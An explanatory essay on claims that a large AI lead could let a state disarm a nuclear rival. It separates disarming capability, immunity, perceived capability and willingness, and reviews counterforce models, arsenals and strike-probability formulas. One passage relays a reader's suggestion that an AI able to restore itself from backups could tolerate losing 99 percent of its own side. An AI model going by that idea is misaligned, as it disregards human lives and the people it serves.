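# Disarming a Nuclear Rival, Escaping Retaliation and Gaining an Advantage: Separate Claims About AI and Deterrence

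## Nuclear retaliation and how AI is said to threaten it

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging another state from an attack, or a lesser hostile act, by the prospect of a nuclear response. The nuclear powers have relied on it to restrain one another since the early Cold War, and the larger ones have designed their forces so that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that a state with a large lead in AI could take away its rivals' ability to retaliate. Following their arguments requires some knowledge of how retaliation works, what weapons the main powers have and where they keep them.

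The threat of retaliation is meant to influence a leader who is considering an attack. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast on global risks, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, said deterrence can work in two ways. The other side may conclude that its objectives require too much sacrifice or are too uncertain to pursue, or that the penalties for acting would outweigh the benefits. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on penalties. It can work even if nobody can stop the attack, as long as the attacker expects the response to do more harm than the gains are worth. Strategists call that level of harm unacceptable damage. The level varies, because a government fighting for its survival may accept losses that it would not accept for a border province.

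A very large arsenal can still deter badly. Albert Wohlstetter made this argument in 1958 in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at RAND, the US research institute that did much of the early thinking on nuclear strategy. Wohlstetter wrote that analysts who compared numbers of bombers and rockets had confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. He argued that a single outdated atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete aircraft, could destroy many modern jets and missiles, so a state needed "a capability to strike second". This is now usually called second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and then respond with a devastating nuclear strike.

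*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university notes, uses D1 for the damage the United States could inflict on the Soviet Union by striking first, with every American weapon intact. D2 is the damage it could still inflict after an all-out Soviet attack on those weapons. D2 is presumably always smaller, and it is the number that matters to a Soviet leader considering an attack. If that leader regards D2 as unacceptable, the attack makes no sense. Adding American warheads that the same attack would destroy raises D1 but not D2.

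When two states each have a second-strike capability against the other, neither can start a nuclear war without inviting its own ruin. This is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) traces its beginning to the late 1950s, whereas the university notes put it at 1968, after a US monopoly, a "delicate balance" and a period of US superiority in the 1960s. The dates probably differ because the sources require different amounts of surviving force before calling destruction assured. MAD applies to pairs of states, so it can hold between the United States and Russia and be doubtful between the United States and North Korea.

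Even a secure arsenal deters only some actions. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Such a threat is more believable when a nuclear state's own territory or the survival of its government is at risk.

### Attacks on weapons and attacks on cities

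Strategists classify nuclear attacks by their targets. A counterforce strike is aimed at a rival's nuclear weapons and the command system that controls them. A countervalue strike is aimed at what the rival values, which in practice means cities and industry.

Destroying a country's nuclear weapons is much harder than destroying its cities. Cities are large, unprotected and immobile, and a warhead that lands a kilometer off target still destroys much of one. Weapons may be behind thick concrete, under the sea or on the move, and their crews may fire them before the attack arrives. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so the defender has a little warning. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to get nearly everything right within that time, because even a late, badly coordinated reply with a small fraction of the defender's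 original force can destroy several cities.

A "splendid first strike" is strategists' term for a counterforce strike so complete that no retaliation follows. A less complete strike may still have a purpose, such as reducing the harm the attacker then suffers. Pimpale notes that planners expected the fallout from even a perfect strike with Cold War weapons to kill tens of millions of people in the target country.

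### How the weapons survive

The United States, Russia and China all spread their long-range weapons over land, sea and air, an arrangement known as a triad. Each type of launcher has a different kind of protection, and an attacker has to overcome all three at about the same time.

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds one missile. Rivals know where the silos are, but to be confident of destroying one, an attacker needs almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. *America's Strategic Deterrent*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favors a strong nuclear force, rates US silos as highly survivable against all but multiple strikes by high-yield warheads. The large number of silos also helps protect the force. The United States keeps 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda,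 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Each missile carries one warhead, so an attacker must use at least one warhead, and probably two or more, for each one it destroys.

Pimpale writes that silo missiles also react fastest and have the hardest communications to disrupt. That makes them suited to launch on warning, in which a government fires its missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. China appears to be moving toward this posture. Kristensen and Korda cite a 2025 Pentagon assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes.

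Mobile launchers are heavy trucks that carry a missile and can fire it from many places. Crews drive them in short bursts, at night or under cloud, and park them under netting or bridges or in tunnels. The truck is easy to destroy, and its only protection is that the attacker doesn't know where it is at the moment of the strike. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 198 mobile ICBM launchers in Russia and 126 missiles in silos. China has about 130 mobile ICBM launchers and about 300 launchers for the shorter-range DF-26, about a third of which have a nuclear role. The United States has no mobile ICBM launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, told 80,000 Hours that Americans would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on their highways.

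Most specialists regard the submarine as the hardest launcher to find. It can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so searchers have to listen for it. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, the sea distorts it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. But a submarine in port lacks this protection, and every navy has some boats in port. The United States owns 14 ballistic missile submarines, but long overhauls and shorter maintenance leave perhaps ten or eleven with missiles aboard. Britain, which has no other nuclear force, normally has one submarine at sea.

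The retaliation a single surviving submarine could deliver varies by country more than general statements suggest. Winter-Levy wrote that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says an American submarine carries about 90 on average and could carry 160 if each of its 20 missiles held eight. A Chinese submarine has 12 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda count one warhead for each.

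Bombers are the most exposed launchers while on the ground. Their crews can protect them by taking off on warning or scattering to other airfields. Commanders can recall a bomber after it has left, but not a missile. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers, leaving a fleet of about 60. Satellite images from that year show Russia dispersed many of its aircraft to three additional bases. Bombers also need time to prepare. SIPRI counts between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide on high alert, all on ballistic missiles.

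### Arsenals in 2026

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes stored warheads that the military could bring into use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total inventory | ICBM launchers | Missile submarines | Nuclear bombers |
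|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | 400 | 14 | 65 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | 324 | 13 | 60 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | about 475 | 6 | 20 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | no estimate | none operational | none listed |

These figures are less certain than they look. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia had declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than SIPRI's estimate. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated for 2026), the Federation of American Scientists' running tally, matches the SIPRI totals, but it doesn't independently confirm them because many of the same people produce both.

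China's warheads are even harder to count. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that they can reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built silos. The SIPRI tables list 320 of these silo launchers but only about 150 warheads for them. If that is right, many of the silos have no nuclear weapon in them, and an attacker who could not tell which would have to strike them all. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that this would still be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

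Unlike the two largest nuclear powers, China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, although US officials have said privately that submarines on patrol may carry some. On an ordinary day, most Chinese launchers therefore could not fire a nuclear weapon until crews had fetched and fitted a warhead. In a crisis, with warheads loaded and trucks dispersed, the arsenal would be a much harder target.

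North Korea may have produced enough nuclear material for at least 90 warheads and assembled about 60. It has several types of ICBM, but there is no public evidence that it has an operational warhead for any of them, and none of its submarine missiles appears to be in service. Its shorter-range missiles can reach South Korea and Japan. Disarming North Korea would be a much smaller undertaking than disarming Russia, but a claim about "a rival's" nuclear forces can refer to either.

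### Three routes to defeating retaliation

Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguish three ways a state might overcome a rival's second-strike capability, and writers on AI have suggested that AI could play a part in each.

One way AI is said to threaten retaliation is by helping an attacker find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. AI systems would combine faint readings from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites to pick out submarines and mobile launchers that human analysts miss, which would shrink the area the attacker has to hit. Pimpale also argues that if AI did most of the engineering work on satellites, underwater drones and missiles, the leading state could afford enough of them to watch whole oceans and strike every target at nearly the same moment.

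A state could also prevent retaliation without destroying the weapons, by keeping the order to fire from reaching them. Leaders learn of an attack and pass instructions to their forces through a network of satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, which in the United States comprises more than 150 systems. AI-assisted hacking would disable the warning sensors, block the launch order or delay it, while better tracking would locate mobile and airborne command posts.

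Missile defense is meant to stop the missiles that the other side still manages to launch after a first strike. AI would help predict the paths of incoming missiles, tell real warheads from decoys and make interceptors cheap enough to build in very large numbers. Pimpale observes that the first strike can be less thorough if the defense is stronger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew on all three in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would probably give the leading state an advantage "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". This prediction contains four claims: that the leading state could destroy its rival's weapons, that any retaliation would do less than unacceptable harm, that leaders on both sides would believe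 this beforehand, and that someone would be willing to order the attack.

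## Four claims and the conclusion they are meant to support

A reader can accept one part of Aschenbrenner's prediction and reject another, because each part requires a different kind of evidence. A sonar engineer may know whether an attacker could find a submarine, but has no special insight into whether a president would order the attack. The definitions below separate the four claims.

1. Disarming capability: the attacker can destroy or disable a stated share of the rival's nuclear forces under stated conditions.
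2. Immunity to retaliation: the rival's remaining means of revenge cannot inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker.
3. Perceived capability: the rival believes that the attacker could disarm it and escape unacceptable damage, whether or not this is true.
4. Willingness to strike: the attacker's decision-makers are ready to order the attack, given the odds, the stakes and the cost of waiting.

Disarming capability comes in degrees, so a claim that a state has it is incomplete without the share of the rival's weapons it could destroy or disable. If the attacker would only disable weapons, how long they would stay disabled matters too. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an attack on a nuclear command system is unlikely to disable it permanently, and that the more realistic aim is to suppress decisions for minutes or hours while the attacker hunts down the remaining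 weapons.

Immunity from retaliation depends on what the attacker's leaders are prepared to lose as well as on what the rival has left. It also requires protection against more than missiles. The same essay points out that a bomb could arrive by coastal torpedo or stealth bomber, that agents could smuggle one in beforehand, and that a desperate state might turn to an engineered bioweapon. Anyone who claims immunity also has to say whose losses count. North Korea's shorter-range missiles threaten South Korea and Japan, so an American president who counted only American cities would reach a different conclusion from one who also counted allied cities.

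Perceived capability is about the rival's beliefs. The attacker's own confidence is separate and mainly affects willingness, since leaders who doubt their plan would work have a reason not to try it.

Writers on AI usually make these claims to reach a conclusion about power. A usable advantage is a political or military gain that a state can obtain by carrying out or threatening a disarming strike. To carry out the strike, a state needs real weapons and leaders who will use them, and it does better if the rival suspects nothing. For a threat to work, the rival must believe that the state is both able and willing to strike, but the state doesn't need the real ability as long as the rival believes the bluff.

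Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a choice between a covert and a public approach. A covert attacker gives the rival less chance to prepare, but can gain only by fighting a nuclear war, and one spy could ruin the plan. A public approach might make the rival give in without a war, but it also reveals to the rival's engineers what they have to defeat. Pimpale concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than defending against retaliation.

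A state may gain nothing it wants even if all four claims hold for it. Kahn (1963), in *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, imagined that China attacked Japan and that the United States responded by disarming China, killing 300 million civilians. In this scenario, the Chinese government then signed the treaty Washington wanted. Kahn thought the United States would "in some real sense" have lost that war, because its allies, the Soviet Union, poorer nations and its own citizens would have seen how it fought.

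### What a testable claim has to specify

In *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, a reissued Cold War analysis, Leitenberg (2026) warns against saying that a counterforce capability either exists or does not. The extent of that capability depends on several interacting conditions, including whether the attacker's own force has already absorbed a strike. Predictions about AI nearly always assume that it has not. They are often vaguer about who the rival is, its alert level, how much warning it gets, the date, and how long it has had to respond.

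Whether a large American lead in AI would undermine deterrence depends most obviously on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives three answers. For China the answer is "probably not", because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. The paper predicts that Russia, which has almost no AI industry, will decline over time, and it describes the small nuclear powers as much easier to disarm. Alliances complicate the question. Pimpale notes that a Chinese attack on the United States would oblige Britain and France to respond under NATO's mutual defense clause. Nobody knows whether they would, but China might have to disarm three countries at once.

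Within days, an alert can increase the number of weapons an attacker has to search for. In peacetime, Pimpale writes, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison, most of their submarines in port and their bombers at known airfields, so the attacker has to search for only a handful of submarines. After an alert, the launchers disperse and more submarines go to sea. An estimate that holds in peacetime could therefore be badly wrong a week into a crisis, when leaders are most likely to consider an attack.

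"Warning" can refer to the minutes before an attack lands or to signs that appear months or years earlier. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons already in orbit, could hit inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess an attack and order retaliation. But a rival that had noticed the submarines gathering, or had read about the orbital weapons years before, would have had earlier warning and might have changed its alert level or its forces.

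A scenario's date determines what technology each side has. Pimpale sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes AI that can do most programming and routine office work but need not be superintelligent. Aschenbrenner's prediction is about superintelligence. Both describe a state that overcomes its rival's deterrent, but evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the other.

Forecasts most easily leave out whether the rival has had time to respond, and Kahn's report shows how much can depend on that. Kahn compared two forces the United States might have by the mid-1970s. One had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a token missile defense and fallout shelters. The other had 2,000 improved Minutemen, a light missile defense and blast shelters for 120 million people. The table gives Kahn's estimates of American deaths if the United States struck first and the Soviet Union aimed its reply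 at people. The US population would have been about 225 million.

| American force | Soviet force | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller force, fallout shelters | The force Kahn expected | 100 to 200 million |
| Larger force, blast shelters | The force Kahn expected | Fewer than 20 million |
| Larger force, blast shelters | The same, plus 5,000 well-protected heavy missiles | Up to 100 to 200 million |

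Kahn assumed these forces and called the comparison oversimplified, so the figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They still show that a claim could be true when the United States finished building and false once the Soviet Union had reacted. Kahn thought the larger American force would probably leave the United States worse off if it provoked the largest Soviet force.

Writers on AI disagree about how this race would go. Pimpale thinks a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build what it needs, and that its stronger AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's optimistic estimate of three years for the Golden Dome missile defense, and argues that a rival would need less time than that to build extra warheads or sabotage the project.

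A complete claim of disarming capability might be that in 2035 the United States could, with 90 percent probability, destroy 95 percent of Russia's deployed warheads in a surprise attack while Russian forces were at peacetime alert, three years after Russia began preparing for such an attack. These numbers are invented, but evidence could count against a claim this specific. A claim of immunity would also need a limit on acceptable losses. A claim about perceived capability has to specify whose belief is meant, since a president and an intelligence service may disagree. A claim about willingness has to specify who decides, what they stand to gain, and what happens if they wait.

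### Why no claim implies another

There are twelve possible inferences from one of the four claims to another, such as "it is immune, so it must be willing". Each fails in at least one of these six cases.

| Case | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could destroy 95 percent of Russia's deployed warheads, but about 90 would survive, enough to ruin many cities | Disarming capability | Immunity |
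| A state could stop any weapon its rival sent, but cannot find the rival's launchers | Immunity | Disarming capability |
| A state has secretly built everything it needs for a safe disarming strike, and its rival suspects nothing | Disarming capability, immunity | Perceived capability |
| A state announces a submarine-tracking network and a missile shield that do not work, and its rival believes the announcement | Perceived capability | Disarming capability, immunity |
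| A state could safely disarm its rival, and the rival knows it, but its leaders will not order the deaths | Disarming capability, immunity, perceived capability | Willingness |
| Leaders facing overthrow order an attack that can destroy only a tenth of the rival's weapons, as the rival is well aware | Willingness | Disarming capability, immunity, perceived capability |

The one partial exception is when the stated share is 100 percent and the attack really achieves it, because the rival then cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. It might still take revenge with bioweapons or the other means mentioned above, so immunity doesn't strictly follow, but disarming comes much closer to guaranteeing it. Arguments that go directly from disarming to immunity often depend on an unstated assumption that the share is very close to 100 percent.

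Analysts recognized decades ago that destroying a rival's weapons may not be enough to escape harm. In December 1960 a Pentagon study, WSEG-50, examined whether the United States could protect itself by attacking Soviet weapons. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the study, it concluded that such attacks alone did not offer high confidence of preventing unacceptable damage, even if the United States struck first. It did not conclude that the attacks would destroy few weapons.

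Hidden and imaginary capabilities both appear among the fifteen strategies in Kahn's report. Under "Expanded Insurance" the United States would keep the means to start a war in desperate circumstances and hide them as far as possible, even at extra cost. Under "Strategy as Currency" a government buys weapons for their political effect, and a facade is good enough "if one can get away with it". People may also overestimate a rival's capabilities without much help from the rival. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, the former defense secretary recalled that when he took office in 1961, an Air Force estimate had convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union was well ahead in nuclear forces. He and a deputy needed three or four weeks to establish that the United States was ahead. The belief had been a major issue in a presidential election, though it concerned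 the size of forces and not a proven Soviet ability to disarm the United States.

Examples of capable states that held back are harder to judge, because outsiders seldom know what the leaders thought they could do. The American Prospect (1994) reported that in 1957 the US military began preparing plans for a preemptive strike on the Soviet Union, and that in July 1961 senior officers and intelligence officials presented an assessment of those plans to President Kennedy. Some of these officials apparently believed that the United States temporarily had outright missile superiority. Kennedy did not attack, but WSEG-50 had given his new administration a reason to doubt that an attack would be safe. The leaders may therefore have held back because they were not confident that the country would escape retaliation.

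China is a clearer example. Kahn expected that for the next decade or two the United States would have no technical difficulty eliminating Chinese strategic forces with a first strike. China tested its first bomb in 1964, the year after the report, and no American president ordered such an attack. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it had also refrained from attacking the Soviet Union.

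No claim implies another, but strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Missile defense or a tolerance for losses can compensate for an incomplete strike. Pimpale writes that an attacker prepared to lose "a city or two" could succeed where one that would accept no losses could not. Kahn's strategies include a similar tradeoff between ability and resolve. In "Contingent Preventive War" the American force is so strong that war would be the coldly calculated response to a Soviet attack on Europe, so the threat is believable with little else behind it. "Credible First Strike" relies on a somewhat weaker force and more resolve. A forecaster who has shown that AI would improve submarine tracking therefore still has to say how good the defense would be and how much loss the leaders would tolerate.

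Technical studies tend to leave willingness aside. Pimpale says that the essay assesses technical, not political, feasibility. *Politically unthinkable*, a study of how strategists construct scenarios for nuclear war, finds this a common weakness. It uses the Cold War scenario of a Soviet first strike as its example, and argues that critics who checked the technical assumptions missed the questions a political critique would have raised. A scenario can get missile accuracy and flight times right without giving a good reason why a government would start the war.

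### Words that cover several claims at once

If one state's AI were powerful enough, all four claims might be true, and the wording would hardly matter. But most arguments concern smaller leads in AI, under which some of the claims hold and others do not, and three common words make it hard to tell the claims apart.

"Neutralize" is the loosest of these terms. Pimpale uses it for putting several countries' arsenals out of action. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses it for intercepting a retaliatory strike, which gives the attacker immunity through defense. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, uses it for disabling weapons before the rival realizes what is happening, and doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this completely. All three uses are reasonable, but a reader told only that AI could "neutralize" a deterrent cannot tell whether the rival's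 missiles would be destroyed, jammed or shot down in flight.

Strategists usually credit the phrase "splendid first strike" to Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst who published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. It usually means a strike so complete that the rival cannot retaliate. That meaning includes both disarming capability and immunity, with the immunity resulting entirely from the completeness of the attack. It doesn't include the rival's beliefs or the attacker's willingness.

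Kahn did not assume that a planner could count on a perfect result. In a 1960 book excerpted in John Wohlstetter's collection *Herman Kahn* (2010), he wrote that the results of missile attacks "are not really mathematically predictable", even with tested missiles. In another excerpt, he put limiting damage to oneself first among an attacker's objectives. An attacker with that objective would still value a strike that fell well short of splendid.

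Officials at the time called much the same combination a "full first strike capability." In 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* defined this as forces able to reduce Soviet retaliatory power until it could no longer do severe damage. McNamara rejected this extreme, along with the opposite extreme of a force that could only destroy cities. A year later the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that a full first-strike capability was not feasible in the period under discussion, according to another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*. Their agreement did not settle whether a less complete strike was feasible or worth having.

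The word "splendid" has since appeared in writing about AI, where it describes a strike on a different target. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Jim Mitre of RAND telling the Senate that artificial general intelligence might enable "a splendid first cyber strike". Mitre meant an attack that would completely disable the victim's ability to strike back by cyberattack, though it could leave all of the victim's nuclear missiles working.

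The term "decisive" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. An actor that meets this definition must be able to keep other states from using nuclear weapons to prevent its domination. The definition doesn't specify how, so it doesn't require a disarming strike. It also sets no limit on the damage the actor suffers along the way, so it doesn't guarantee immunity in the sense used here. No one else has to know about the advantage. The definition covers only ability; Bostrom treated willingness separately and discussed reasons why an actor with the advantage might hold back.

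Later writers have kept the term "decisive strategic advantage" but changed its meaning. Pimpale applies it to a state that can incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without receiving unacceptable damage in return, so the definition requires both disarming capability and immunity. Delaney requires only that the chance of failing to achieve one's objectives against any adversary be negligible. Delaney uses a separate term, "overwhelming strategic advantage", for achieving them at negligible cost, and notes that a United States with a decisive strategic advantage might still put some of its cities at risk if part of China's arsenal survived. By Pimpale's definition, the United States would then have a decisive strategic advantage only if its leaders regarded the possible loss of those cities as acceptable.

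*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also considers willingness to accept harm. In a reply to a reader, its author writes that the lead an actor needs depends on how much it minds being hurt. A democracy that cares about its civilians would have to be nearly certain of escaping catastrophe before it struck. An authoritarian government might accept worse odds, and the reader had suggested that an AI able to restore itself from backups could tolerate losing 99 percent of its own side. On this usage, two states with identical weapons and the same rival could differ in whether they have a decisive advantage.

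## Being able to destroy most of a rival's nuclear forces

To estimate what share of a rival's forces an attack would destroy, analysts usually begin with a single weapon. The attacker has to know where the weapon is, get a warhead there before the weapon moves or fires, and destroy it. The attack fails if any step fails, so analysts multiply the probabilities of success at each of the three steps.

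An attacker can raise the last probability by using more than one warhead. If a single warhead destroys its target with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n warheads fail independently of one another, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.8, two warheads have a 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, chance of destroying the target. If the attacker also has a 0.95 chance of knowing the location and a 0.95 chance of arriving in time, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.87. A third warhead would add about three percentage points. Adding more could not raise the probability much above 0.90, because extra warheads don't help an attacker who has the wrong location or arrives late.

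Against 100 launchers with these odds, the attacker should expect about 13 to survive. How far the result could differ from that average depends on whether the failures are independent. If they are, the chance of destroying all 100 is less than one in a million. If they all have the same cause, such as a fatal flaw in the tracking program, the attacker has an 87 percent chance of destroying all 100 and a 13 percent chance of destroying none, though the average is still 87 destroyed. Real attacks would fall somewhere between these extremes. Relying on one AI system to find every launcher would move an attack toward the second extreme, making it more likely that the attacker destroys either all of the launchers or none.

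### Silos and missile accuracy

Silos are the simplest targets to model because their locations are known. Matthew Bunn and Kosta Tsipis explained in Scientific American (1983) that analysts express a silo's hardness as the blast pressure needed to destroy it. By most estimates, the American Minuteman silos of the time could withstand up to 2,000 pounds per square inch, while about 5 will destroy most houses.

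The standard formula for a single warhead compares two distances. R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo, and C is the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the warheads land. The probability of destroying the silo is:

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

The value of p is 0.5 when R equals C, 0.79 when R is 1.5 times C, and 0.94 when R is twice C. R grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, so halving C raises p as much as making the bomb eight times more powerful. Analysts then multiply p by the probability that the missile works.

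Missiles have become much more accurate. The political scientist Keir Lieber calculated that an American submarine missile had an 80 percent chance of destroying a hardened target, compared with less than 10 percent in 1985, according to Inside Science, a news service of the American Institute of Physics. The formula above implies that R/C roughly quadrupled, through better accuracy, larger warheads or both. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of success, firing two at each of Russia's 126 silo missiles would leave about five intact.

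That estimate assumes the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land. If Russia launched on warning, most of the silo force would escape, however accurate the American warheads were. The probability that the warheads arrive in time therefore depends mainly on Russian sensors and decisions, and it is much harder to estimate than the effect of a blast on a silo.

### The models of a strike on Russia

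The best-known calculation of a complete disarming strike, in *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006), used a simple nuclear exchange model, which assigns one side's warheads to the other side's weapons and counts how many weapons survive. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States was close to being able to destroy the long-range nuclear arsenals of both Russia and China with a first strike, which they called nuclear primacy. For Russia, this meant destroying every strategic launcher.

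The result depended on surprise. Lieber and Press thought an attack had a reasonable chance of success if Russian forces were at peacetime alert, but would probably fail against an alerted arsenal. In peacetime, most submarines are in port and most launchers are in garrison, so an attacker can target much of the force at known, fixed locations.

Pavel Podvig, an analyst who tracks Russian nuclear forces, replied in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that the Cold War had shown primacy to be "a notoriously poorly defined and elusive goal". In a 2013 passage that cites *The End of MAD?*, Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, objected more specifically to modeling that ignores all uncertainty and gives the United States perfect intelligence. Perfect intelligence means setting the probability of locating a target at 1 in the calculation above. That is nearly accurate for silos,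 but the hardest question is whether the United States can locate submarines at sea, and this value assumes that it can.

The forces modeled in 2006 have also changed. Lieber and Press based their conclusion partly on a Russian arsenal that had "sharply eroded" and on Chinese modernization at a "glacial pace". China now has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, so applying their conclusion about China to 2026 would require a new calculation.

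Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued more broadly that accurate missiles had made hardened silos less safe and that better remote sensing had done the same to hidden weapons. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas raised the main technical objection in *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder et al., 2019), a published exchange between the two sides. They wrote that the 2017 article gave no technically valid basis for calling American missile submarines vulnerable.

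The objection does not weaken the argument about silos. Snyder (2024) later wrote that improvements in missile accuracy have continued to make silos less survivable. So the two sides disagree mostly about hidden weapons. If a strike destroyed every silo but missed the submarines, the United States, for example, would still have hundreds of warheads.

### The models of a strike on China

China has long had a smaller and less ready force than Russia, so modelers have found China easier to disarm. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used an exchange model to test whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu concluded that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured". China nevertheless seemed content with its deterrent, and Wu inferred that its leaders needed only some chance of retaliating.

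*Is the Hunt Back On?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) after Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, applied Wu's model to China's 2025 forces and to a larger force imagined for 2035. An American nuclear strike would be expected to destroy every silo in the 2025 force, but two or three silo missiles would survive in 2035. The calculation assumes that by 2035 half the missiles have warheads fitted in peacetime and that China doesn't launch them under attack. Launching under attack would be difficult with the three early-warning satellites that CSIS counts today.

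Alert levels made much more difference to China's mobile missiles. In peacetime they sit in known garrisons, and very few would survive. In the modeled crisis, crews drive them to underground sites, and American sensors get several chances to detect them on the way. CSIS estimated that even a considerably larger force on high alert could be reduced in the 2030s to at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Thirty such warheads would still devastate American cities. The estimate is that low because CSIS assumed that American surveillance keeps improving and used cautious figures for the reliability of Chinese warheads.

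CSIS did not conclude that the United States could safely attempt such a strike, pointing out that if it had to keep half its deployed weapons in reserve against Russia, an attack on China would use up too many of the rest. Estimates for January 2026 support this. Half of the 1,770 deployed American warheads is 885, but aiming two at each of China's roughly 475 intercontinental launchers would take 950, even without targeting medium-range missiles, submarine bases, airfields or command posts. Conventional cruise missiles could cover part of the shortfall, but CSIS noted that they lack the range to hit silo fields deep inside China and that a war might already have used up the supply.

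The model is therefore good evidence that few Chinese weapons would survive if the United States aimed enough accurate warheads at each one. Whether the United States has enough warheads to spare is a separate question. Better AI would ease a shortage only by reducing the number of warheads needed to destroy each hidden launcher.

### Finding mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is easiest to destroy just after it is spotted and becomes harder to destroy as it drives away. Suppose a satellite spots a truck that then travels at 60 kilometers an hour, and that a warhead can destroy any truck within 3 kilometers of where it explodes. After 10 minutes the truck could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of where it was seen, and the attacker would need about 11 warheads to cover that area. After 30 minutes the radius is 30 kilometers and the attacker would need about 100. The area grows with the square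 of both time and speed, so small changes in either can greatly change the number of warheads needed. The numbers in this example are invented, and real trucks mostly have to follow roads, which helps the attacker.

AI could shorten the delay between sighting a launcher and making a decision, or predict which hiding place the crew will choose. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can process. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives anyone training an image-recognition program plenty of examples. Machine learning is well suited to finding a known kind of truck in a vast set of images. This is probably the strongest technical argument that AI could help disarm a rival.

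Recent wars offer some evidence, although no one has ever seriously tried to hunt down a nuclear power's launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, American pilots struggled to find Iraqi Scud launchers. CSIS regards Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran as a closer comparison, because the stakes were higher and Israel had spent years preparing, which included smuggling attack drones into Iran. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in later waves.

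This was a remarkable success for Israel, but the same result against nuclear missiles would be a disaster, because two thirds of the launchers survived. Israel also had days to work. Aircraft need control of the air to wait above an area until a launcher appears, and CSIS says the United States couldn't count on having that over China.

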